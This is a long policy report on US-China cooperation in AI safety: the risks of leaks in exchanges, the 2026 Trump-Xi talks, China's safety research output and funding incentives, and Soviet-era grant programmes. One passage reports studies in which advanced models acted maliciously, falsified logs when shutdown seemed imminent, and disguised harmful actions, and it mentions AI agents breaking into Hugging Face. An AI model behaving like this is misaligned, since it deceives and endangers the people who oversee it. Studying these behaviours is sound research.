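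Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is that a country will use the process to promote standards that favour its own companies.

Verification means checking a specific claim about a system, for example that a company trained a model on a particular set of data. The partners can agree in advance on what to check, so that an inspector does not need to learn anything else. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice its security arrangements, and a dishonest partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

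Evaluations are riskier because a good test has to get a model to perform as well as it can. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A rival that learns such a technique from a safety test can use it to improve its own models' performance. Unlike tests for false or biased answers, tests for biological or cyber weapons may also reveal expert knowledge about the weapons.

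Infrastructure includes shared computing and software for running experiments. A partner could use the same chips to train a more powerful model, although the other partners might notice.

These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure leaks from past projects. They also rated only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for future work. Protocols are rated safest partly because they produce little new knowledge, so a government that chose topics by risk alone could choose an exchange that taught its researchers almost nothing. Scalable oversight and deception by AI systems, two of the neglected problems in technical safety, have no rating of their own.

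### Leaks and espionage

Opponents of exchange argue that nobody can reliably separate safety knowledge from other technical knowledge. A visitor who comes to learn how a company tests its models will also see how it organises its experiments and perhaps hear which training methods have failed. Such unwritten knowledge is also what makes visits valuable. An intelligence service could recruit the visitor, and background checks will miss some spies. The American exchange with Chinese nuclear laboratories ended amid accusations in the late 1990s that China had stolen warhead designs.

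Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998, shows that a foreign laboratory can train people who later build competitors. Its first director later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team at the laboratory developed deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning, but American companies could use the method too because the team published it. The case involved capability research, so it is weaker evidence about a narrow exchange on safety.

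RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting and avoid technical matters altogether. Yet it also warns that later cooperation might depend on experts getting to know each other now. These two points conflict, because officials who discuss incident reporting will not build the technical relationships that complex safeguards may require.

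Supporters of exchange reply that governments can control what visitors see. Researchers could meet in a third country and work on a model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to open its own laboratories. They could publish all their results, so that no partner gained a private advantage. Early trials suggest that institutes can also run tests in secure computing environments that keep the test questions hidden. These measures reduce what a spy could steal, but they don't eliminate the risk of spying.

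An exchange that leaks information can still reduce the danger overall. Suppose it saves the developers of the most advanced AI three months of safety research. At the yearly rate in Gan's model of catastrophic risk, that adds about 0.26 to the stock of safety knowledge, which cuts the danger by 23%. The exchange would then increase the danger only if it also raised the part that comes from capabilities by more than about 29%. The three months is an invented figure, and the calculation depends on Gan's assumption that today's safety knowledge will protect people from stronger systems.

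The calculation also leaves out the leading country's military or commercial advantage, which governments may care about most. An exchange could make a catastrophic accident less likely but also reduce that advantage. Someone who fears losing the race more than an accident can accept the whole argument and still oppose the exchange.

Exchanges can also harm the researchers who take part. American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened. A government that wants its researchers to join an exchange may therefore have to assure them in writing that it will not count against them later.

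### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official cooperation then largely lapsed. In spring 2026, China Focus still doubted that any formal arrangement would follow while Trump was president.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

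Trump also set limits on it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States led China by at least a year and that "I'm not looking to open it up". Experts interviewed by VOA did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, said at a panel discussion that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

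An incident channel would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and technical staff would have to assess them. A likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Agents have already carried out break-ins, as when hundreds built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Safety researchers could also learn from such reports which failures happen outside the laboratory, but only if the governments let them see the reports.

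In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new dialogue would go further. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The risk depends on what officials share. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation methods, such as how to draw information about pathogens out of a model, harder to exchange safely than protocols, such as who must approve a release and how long testing takes.

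#### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm mood but continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls.

The clearest result concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons. China's state news agency gave a more general account, saying Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI together and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

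Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Press accounts of the meeting mention no joint research, no money for it and no new permission for scientists to take part. They also don't report whether the dialogue itself has met or whether officials have exchanged the testing practices Bessent described. The governments may have agreed on more than they announced, but a researcher who wanted to start a joint project could not rely on anything made public so far.

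Shared computing has become less likely. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. A joint research cluster, an idea that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, would directly conflict with that policy.

Exchanging test procedures would not require Trump to open up America's technology. Institutes in both countries could run the same tests on a model that is already public, compare scores and work out why they differ. They would need to share questions and scoring rules, but not their own models or chips. A joint test of either country's most advanced unreleased model would be much harder to reconcile with what Trump said in September.

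## What would move AI researchers in China toward safety?

China has one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers, and the state pays for much of their work. Even a small shift in their topics toward technical safety could add a lot to the field. Many of them could do this work, but China's grants, promotions and jobs seldom reward them for choosing it.

### The size of the pool

China produced about 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The think tank MacroPolo tracked leading researchers by their authorship at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It found that 28% worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Nearly half of all the researchers had earned their first degree in China, so many had since moved abroad. China's share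 has probably grown since these figures were collected.

China's share of AI safety research is smaller than its 23% share of all AI publications. ETO counts 6,772 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 12% of the world total, compared with 11,829 for the United States. At a 23% share, China would have produced about 13,000.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of the country's own |
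|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4% |

The six-year totals overstate the present gap between China and the United States. If output grew at a steady rate in each country, China published about 460 articles in 2019 and 2,100 in 2024, while the United States published about 1,500 and 2,500.

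Chinese safety articles have fewer citations on average, but more of them are recent and have had less time to be cited. A Chinese article is about as likely as an American one to be highly cited, which seems to mean being in roughly the top tenth worldwide. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 such articles, more than any other institution.

The limits of ETO's count apply here too. It defines safety broadly, and it omits articles in Chinese, which affects China's total most. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. ETO's editions also cover different years and may classify papers differently, so subtracting an old total from a new one would not reliably measure growth.

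Growth rates can mislead when the starting number is small. India's rate of 1,481% is four times China's, but on the same assumption of steady growth, India went from only about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. Indian articles average 13 citations, and few have become influential, even allowing for how new they are. India has many people who could work on safety, and its AI safety institute, like China's, is a coalition of existing institutions. For now, a funder looking for experienced safety researchers would find far more in China.

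### What one percentage point would add

ETO's earlier estimate that safety accounts for about 2% of AI research implies roughly 375,000 AI articles a year worldwide. If China produces 23% of them, it publishes about 86,000 a year, and moving one percentage point of that work to safety would add about 860 safety articles. The *AI Index* counts only about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, so by its count the same shift would add about 560.

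An extra 560 to 860 articles would be a moderate increase in the broad category, but a very large one in research on the most advanced systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, separately counts Chinese papers on this "frontier" safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put the average at nearly 15 a month. The 2026 edition counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

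At 57 a month, China would publish about 680 frontier safety papers a year, so a shift of one percentage point toward frontier safety could roughly double the total. One month is a shaky basis for a yearly figure, though, because conference deadlines bunch papers together. The shift would also have to produce new frontier safety work rather than relabelled robustness projects.

### Who does the work now?

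Concordia's 2026 report identifies 28 key research groups, up from 11 in the 2024 edition. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, where researchers can often choose their own questions, so some of this growth may have happened without official instruction to study safety.

Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, is the largest contributor and co-authored about one in ten of the papers. It has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM family of language models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which compares Chinese institutions with foreign AI safety institutes, points out that safety is not the lab's stated focus, although it built a widely used platform for testing AI models and a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench.

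Tsinghua has 588 articles in ETO's broader count, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon University, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has 494. Among companies, Tencent has 162, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76, not counting any work they keep private.

Some of this research addresses the problems that Silva found neglected at the leading conferences. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that put ten advanced models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and some falsified logs when shutdown seemed imminent. Researchers at Fudan University built automated test environments and found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what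 they were doing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart to foreign safety institutes, has few staff of its own, if any. Launched in February 2025, it is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large government think tank. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It does not appear to test models itself, although several of its members do.

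The association gives more influence to established experts such as Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but it does not provide jobs for doctoral students. In *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay, Nick Corvino argues that the lack of jobs is the main obstacle. He met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full-time, but found few places for them outside an underfunded doctorate and a handful of posts.

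In the United States and Britain, philanthropists pay for many such posts. Corvino estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese money. Most of the Chinese total went to established causes such as health and education, and about 10% went to scientific research of every kind.

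Corvino's essay rests partly on personal experience and private conversations, and according to EconoTimes there are no published figures on how much funding independent safety groups in China receive. But a shortage of jobs outside the state and the large companies would explain why nearly three quarters of the key groups are at universities. It also means anyone who wants to move Chinese researchers toward safety has to work mostly with the incentives of a university career.

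### What a university researcher stands to gain or lose

A Chinese professor needs grants to run a laboratory, and university managers use grants and papers to judge who deserves promotion. Many also value talent titles, such as the distinguished young scholar awards of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research. A title brings research money and often better pay, and it raises the university's standing. Because the main awards for young scientists have age limits, spending three years learning a new field is a considerable risk for a researcher in their late thirties.

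Computer science departments in China often rank papers using the China Computer Federation's list of conferences and journals, which puts NeurIPS in its top category. A NeurIPS paper on detecting deception therefore counts as much as one on training models faster, so researchers lose little by working on safety if they can publish the work at the usual conferences. But those who write long theoretical notes or build testing software get little formal credit, even though such work may be useful.

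The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) lets Chinese scientists propose safety research that no official has asked for. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports that the foundation will support nearly 70,000 projects across all sciences in 2026, with a jump in the number for young researchers. Applicants still have to convince reviewers who may know little about alignment.

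Larger national grants come with limits that can matter more than the money. The application notice for the national major programme on next-generation AI, reprinted by 科学网 as *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026), requires project leaders to spend at least six months a year on the project. Someone already leading another national major or key research project cannot apply to lead a new one, and cannot resign from the existing project in order to apply. Leaders and core members may generally hold or apply for no more than two such projects at a time.

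These rules stop famous professors from collecting grants for work they have no time to do. They also prevent a professor who already has two projects from taking on a safety project until an existing grant ends, unless officials exempt the new programme from the cap. In the American data that Myers studied, more money made scientists somewhat more willing to change topic, but it cannot have that effect on a professor whom the cap prevents from accepting a new grant.

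Companies offer another career, with far more computing power than most universities have. There seems to be no public comparison of pay for safety and capability researchers at Chinese companies, but rivalry between companies gives staff a reason to stay in capability work even when they worry about it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. Liu reasons that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems and his career would end anyway. A grant would not change that reasoning, though a well-paid safety post at DeepSeek might.

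Some companies are creating jobs in AI safety. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had set up a new safety department. Chinese start-ups also sell safety testing to other firms. Such departments and start-ups depend on what managers or customers will pay for, so they are more likely to hire people to prevent embarrassing answers or data leaks than to study how to oversee systems that do not yet exist.

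### What the state's grants ask for

Public calls for proposals show what officials want researchers to do. One of the most relevant is the call for the NSFC's programme on explainable AI. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists "poor robustness, poor explainability, strong data dependence" as basic problems of current AI. The foundation planned to support about 24 projects.

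| Kind of project | Number | Direct costs for each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 15 | 400,000 yuan | 3 years |
| Key support | About 6 | 3 million yuan | 4 years |
| Integrated | About 3 | 8–12 million yuan | 4 years |

The total is 48 to 60 million yuan (about $7 million to $8 million), less than a quarter of the Alignment Project's budget. Most of the 17 research directions, such as drug research, virtual cells, rare diseases and the design of new metals, are not about safety. One direction is to make AI more reliable by combining it with formal logic, and another includes work on recognising unfamiliar inputs, but none mentions alignment, deception or human oversight.

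The mixture reflects the programme's stated aim of supporting China's dominant position in international scientific competition. The programme favours projects that develop new AI methods or apply them to science, so capability spillovers are part of what the state is paying for. A team that studies why a model works could win money, but so could one that uses a more explainable model to predict chemical reactions. One of the integrated projects must train a new language model with at least 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

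The entry rules also exclude many possible newcomers. Applicants must have a senior professional title, so postdoctoral researchers and graduate students cannot lead a project. The 2026 call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南*, keeps the same scientific aims.

The national major programme is more ambitious, and its stated goals have even less to do with safety. Its guide, 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), sets the aim of bringing Chinese AI to a world-leading level, including sound laws and ethical norms, but the aim does not mention technical safety. In one of the guide's six two-year tasks, teams build AI agents that generate scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. The teams have to make these agents run safely, but the task is not to research safety itself.

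Provincial governments run their own programmes, and some mention safety. Hunan's guide, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, lists "built-in safety" of large models as one topic in a line that also covers new model architectures and multi-agent systems. Jiangsu's guide, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026), includes safe, trustworthy and controllable models at the end of a long task on AI for particular industries. The task's targets include accuracy at least 20% better than a general model's and a response time of at most 50 milliseconds. A team that must meet these targets will put most of its effort into them, unless the province sets an equally firm target for safety.

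### A list that anyone can answer

*Jiebang guashuai* (roughly "take the notice and take command") is a hybrid of grant and prize in which teams bid to solve problems on an official list. It is meant to open public research to people without famous names, so in principle the most capable team wins, whatever its rank or seniority. The government usually pays part of the cost as the work proceeds and checks the result against set targets.

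The practice is now a routine administrative tool. 江苏省科学技术厅's *关于印发《2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南》及组织申报项目的通知* (2026) lists eight fields in which Jiangsu will use it, alongside direct assignment and normal competition. The practice could suit safety research, because a strong computer scientist with no record in alignment would have a reasonable chance.

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度“AI+”方向“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单及AI赋能生物育种征集方向* (2026) shows how officials write the targets. Its first item is a security gate that uses AI to find hidden electronic devices. The gate must detect at least 99.5% of phones, 95% of smart glasses and watches, and 90% of small devices such as wireless earphones, with somewhat lower targets for devices in plastic cases. It must raise false alarms over ordinary metal objects no more than 1% of the time.

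These targets work well for a gate because an inspector can carry a phone through it 1,000 times and count the failures. Officials could write a similar item for detecting planted backdoors, but not for scalable oversight. So although *jiebang guashuai* lets new people compete, it favours problems that someone can already define, as inducement prizes do.

### Cash for papers

China has already tested on a large scale how researchers respond to payments for results. From the 1990s, universities paid staff for articles in journals covered by international indexes. In *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected the payment rules of 100 Chinese universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016, the average reward for an article in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000.

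*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to *Science* from many countries as they introduced different incentives. Where researchers could earn cash bonuses, submissions rose much more than acceptances. Incentives tied to a researcher's career had better results. The countries were also changing in other ways, but the result makes sense because a bonus makes it worth submitting even a paper with little chance of being accepted.

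Bonuses for safety papers would probably have a similar effect. Most of the old rewards depended on the journal rather than the topic, so they encouraged scientists to publish in prestigious places but not to study any particular subject. A bonus for safety would give researchers a reason to change topic, but the easiest way to earn it would be to add a paragraph about safety to a paper they were already writing. AI writing tools make that even easier now than it was in 2011.

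In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding people directly for papers in indexed journals. They also told evaluators to rely less on paper counts and more on a few representative works, some of them in Chinese journals. This could help safety researchers, who might win promotion for one important result instead of ten small ones. It also gives more power to evaluators, who may not consider safety important. If more safety work appears in Chinese journals as a result, ETO's count won't include it.

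### Paying people to move

From about 2011, the Young Thousand Talents programme brought early-career scientists, most of them Chinese, back from foreign universities by offering each a personal payment of 500,000 yuan and a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan.

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) evaluated the programme in the *Science* article *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* They found that it attracted very good scientists but not the very best, who more often turned the offer down. After moving, the recruits published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who stayed abroad. Shi and colleagues attribute this mostly to bigger budgets and larger teams.

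The comparison cannot fully rule out other differences, because people who accept an offer may already expect to do well in China. Still, the recruits gained their own laboratories and the money to staff them, which young scientists usually lack. This package costs far more than a bonus, but it pays for the research itself. The programme moved scientists to another country without asking them to change their topics, so a similar scheme for safety would have to choose people partly by what they planned to study.

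### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official can use it for preventing a chatbot from helping someone make a poison, stopping it from criticising the Communist Party, or protecting a company's servers from hackers. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, therefore renders the word as "safety/security".

CAICT's tests show how broad the term is. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that the think tank's 2026 programme covers the safety or security of AI smartphones, programs that write code and the platforms used to build models. In an earlier test, CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also found real weaknesses in how 15 Chinese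 models handled coding requests, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that the "overwhelming majority" of the staff time Chinese companies spend on required tests goes to political and social content. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research finding that political requirements have become more common in China's technical standards for AI that generates text and images.

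The people in charge of standards also come largely from security work. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a new group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who has called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. One of the four vice-chairs works for CAICT, and the others come from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. The group's 2026 priorities include safeguards for AI agents, but also data security and personal information.

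Suppose a province announced 100 million yuan for AI *anquan* and spent 50 million on content filters, 30 million on network security and 20 million on controlling AI agents. A foreign observer who translated *anquan* as "safety" would overstate spending on technical safety research about fivefold. Similar confusion is possible in English. Britain's October package included money for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and newspapers reported it under the heading of AI security.

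Some content-control skills carry over to safety work. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents with the same methods it uses for questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and engineers who look for ways around one kind of refusal can look for ways around the other. Funding for content control may therefore help train people who could later work on preventing misuse. It is less useful for scalable oversight or interpretability. It also gives researchers a reason to avoid some findings, since a method that makes a model more honest could make it more willing to discuss forbidden subjects.

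A narrowly worded call would reduce this ambiguity, as it does with relabelling. For example, officials could ask for methods that detect when an agent hides a failed task from its user.

### Is Beijing's interest mainly diplomatic?

If Chinese leaders support AI safety mostly to gain influence abroad, they have little reason to pay for research at home. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's design fits that view, since it gives China a representative at international meetings without imposing safety tests on Chinese companies.

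Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Some American critics, such as McGuire in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argue that Beijing would not negotiate about AI safety in good faith. Even if that is right, China might still fund safety research for its own protection.

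China has also shown signs of commitment at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that in 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first meeting dedicated to AI development and safety since 2018. In April 2026 ten government bodies issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects before they begin. That month TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about the use of AI in biology.

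Beijing has also shown that it will slow companies down over risks it takes seriously. Sheehan recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. The rules were mainly about content, but officials could use the same system to require tests for hacking or deception. Companies would then have to hire people who can run those tests, and universities would have a reason to train them.

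In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer says she thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view would welcome research that makes Chinese AI more reliable and resist anything that slows it down. The NSFC's funding calls seem to fit this view, since they present poor explainability as an obstacle to better AI.

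The Chinese government has gone beyond diplomatic meetings and statements by issuing rules and running tests, but a large budget for technical safety research is still hard to find. Governments can issue rules faster than they can set up research programmes, so the money may come later. For now, the growth in Chinese safety papers is probably due more to individual researchers and a few institutions than to a national decision.

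### The price of a larger shift

The NSFC's grant sizes give a rough idea of what a dedicated programme might cost. A Chinese programme as large as the Alignment Project, about 250 million yuan, could support about 84 teams at 3 million yuan per four-year project. If each team published four safety papers a year and 40% of those would have been written anyway, the programme would add about 200 papers a year. That is between a quarter and a third of the papers needed for the one-percentage-point shift, so the full shift would cost roughly $100 million to $150 million over four years.

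The output of each team and the 40% are guesses, and NSFC grants cover only direct costs, so universities would have to pay the indirect costs. But China could easily afford the sum, since it spent almost $32 billion on basic research in 2023, according to China Daily's *Report outlines path to stronger fundamental research in China* (2026). Rules on who may apply and what counts afterward could be harder to change.

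Under the present rules, a programme would mostly reach senior professors who already have other projects. To reach more people, officials could let postdoctoral researchers lead small grants and exempt safety projects from the cap. They could also tell the committees that award talent titles to accept a widely used safety test in place of some papers as evidence of achievement. A young researcher could then spend several years on safety and still have a normal career, which Corvino found few people in China can now expect.

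## Can one country's money and prizes reach researchers in a rival country?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments and a private foundation paid tens of thousands of its scientists to stay in civilian research. The scientists badly needed the money, and the Russian government let them take it. China funds many of its AI researchers well and controls foreign funding closely, so a programme to fund safety research there would need a different design.

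### The science centre in Moscow

Western officials feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay these scientists to do peaceful research. A feud between President Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed its opening until March 1994 (Alessi and Lehman, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, 1998).

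A Russian institute seeking funding first sent its proposal, with the names and specialities of its scientists, to a Russian government agency. If the agency approved it, the centre checked the science and the number of weapons scientists involved, then sent the proposal to the member governments. In Washington, experts from the national laboratories graded it, and officials looked for possible military uses. The centre's board approved projects by consensus, but one country could fund a project alone.

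The centre paid tax-free salaries directly into the scientists' bank accounts. Russia provided the centre's offices and staff and covered the institutes' overheads. By mid-1998 the centre had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, involving 21,000 people, or a little over $8,000 per person. Alessi and Lehman credit its success partly to Russia taking part as an equal and not merely as a recipient of aid. Lehman chaired the centre's board, so this is an insider's judgement.

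By 2012 the centre had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. Russia had already decided to leave. The Moscow Times reported in 2011 that the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's creation, considered its mission accomplished. By then Russia held almost $500 billion in reserves and found foreign aid embarrassing. A retired American general suggested that Russia's security services also worried about scientists giving away secrets.

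President Medvedev signed the decree on withdrawal in August 2010, but the Moscow office stayed open until July 2015 so that projects could finish. The centre then moved to Kazakhstan, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

Some of the money may have helped the weapons institutes. Officials at Russian and Ukrainian laboratories told US congressional investigators, who were examining similar programmes run by the Energy Department, that foreign grants had helped to recruit and keep important staff. A grant to a Chinese laboratory that works on both safety and more powerful models could have the same effect, even if the laboratory spent all of it on safety.

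### What $500 could do

The financier George Soros created a separate foundation for Soviet science in December 1992. It had no panel to judge proposals and gave $500 to any qualifying applicant who had published at least three papers in listed journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, reports that this was about a year's salary, and that the foundation paid the grants only four months after announcing them.

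The cut-off made it possible to estimate the grants' effects. Scientists with two qualifying papers were probably much like those with three, but only the second group could get the money, so a sudden difference between the groups' later careers is likely to be due to the grant. In the published version of the study, Ganguli (2017) finds that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science, and that these effects were long-lasting.

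More than 28,000 scientists received grants of $500 each, for a total of about $14 million, which made the programme very cheap. American biomedical researchers, by contrast, needed an extra $1 million a year to make a moderate change of topic. The two figures measure different things, since the Soviet scientists could carry on with their existing work. Ganguli attributes the large effect of the grants to the Soviet scientists having few other sources of money.

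In the 2011 version, the $500 grants appear to have kept some scientists from leaving the country in Moscow, but not elsewhere. An additional $1,000 for the research teams of the most cited scientists seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate later, probably because they had kept publishing and remained attractive to foreign employers. A funder that wants safety researchers to build up the field in China could likewise end up helping them leave.

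Soros had meant the programme as a stopgap. Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that when the foundation cut back about three years later, it worried most that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants.

### Did Western grants keep scientists from hostile states?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to find out whether Western aid had reduced the danger that such scientists would work for rogue states. Half of them had received Western grants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21% of the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the others.

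This difference is weaker evidence than Ganguli's. Most of the scientists without Western grants had never applied for one, and people who seek Western money may already be less inclined to work for North Korea. Rejected applicants would be a better comparison, but there were only about 70. The scientists also reported what they would consider doing, not what they had done. Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the survey researchers into its institutes, and the US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate that programme's effects.

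Grants from Russian sources did not reduce scientists' willingness to work for hostile states, according to a 2005 conference abstract on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Contact with foreign colleagues may therefore have mattered as well as the money. But Russian and Western funders may also have chosen different kinds of scientists.

### Why China is a harder case

A Chinese AI professor doesn't depend on foreign money to stay in science, because the state pays for much of the research and companies compete for people who can build large models. If a professor earns 300,000 yuan a year, a grant worth a year's pay would be about $42,000, more than 80 times the size of a Soros grant. Even a grant that large might not change much, because the professor would have other ways to pay for research.

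The political bargain would also differ from the one in the 1990s, when Russia got foreign money for institutes it couldn't afford to run and its scientists stayed at home. Beijing has less to gain from a programme that pays Chinese researchers to follow priorities set in London or Washington. It could suspect that the programme was meant to slow Chinese AI down or to collect information about it.

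The comparison better fits young people in China who want to work on safety but have few posts to apply for and lack the senior title that state grants often require. If Ganguli is right that money has the most effect where it is scarce, small grants to them would achieve more than large ones to established professors.

### What American law allows

Most US agencies award prizes under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. An individual winner, whether competing alone or in a group, must be an American citizen or permanent resident. A private company must be incorporated in the United States and have its main place of business there. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence can therefore win, but a colleague in Beijing without it can't. The Pentagon also has prize powers under a separate law, and private foundations can set their own rules.

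A different restriction applies to money from China for American researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people on federally funded research projects from "malign" foreign talent programmes. These are programmes backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that offer pay or other benefits in return for certain commitments, such as recruiting other scientists or keeping the arrangement secret. The ban generally doesn't cover conference talks or open joint research. A Chinese prize for published safety work would probably be lawful, but an American winner might have to disclose it. Universities must also report support of $50,000 or more from sources in these countries.

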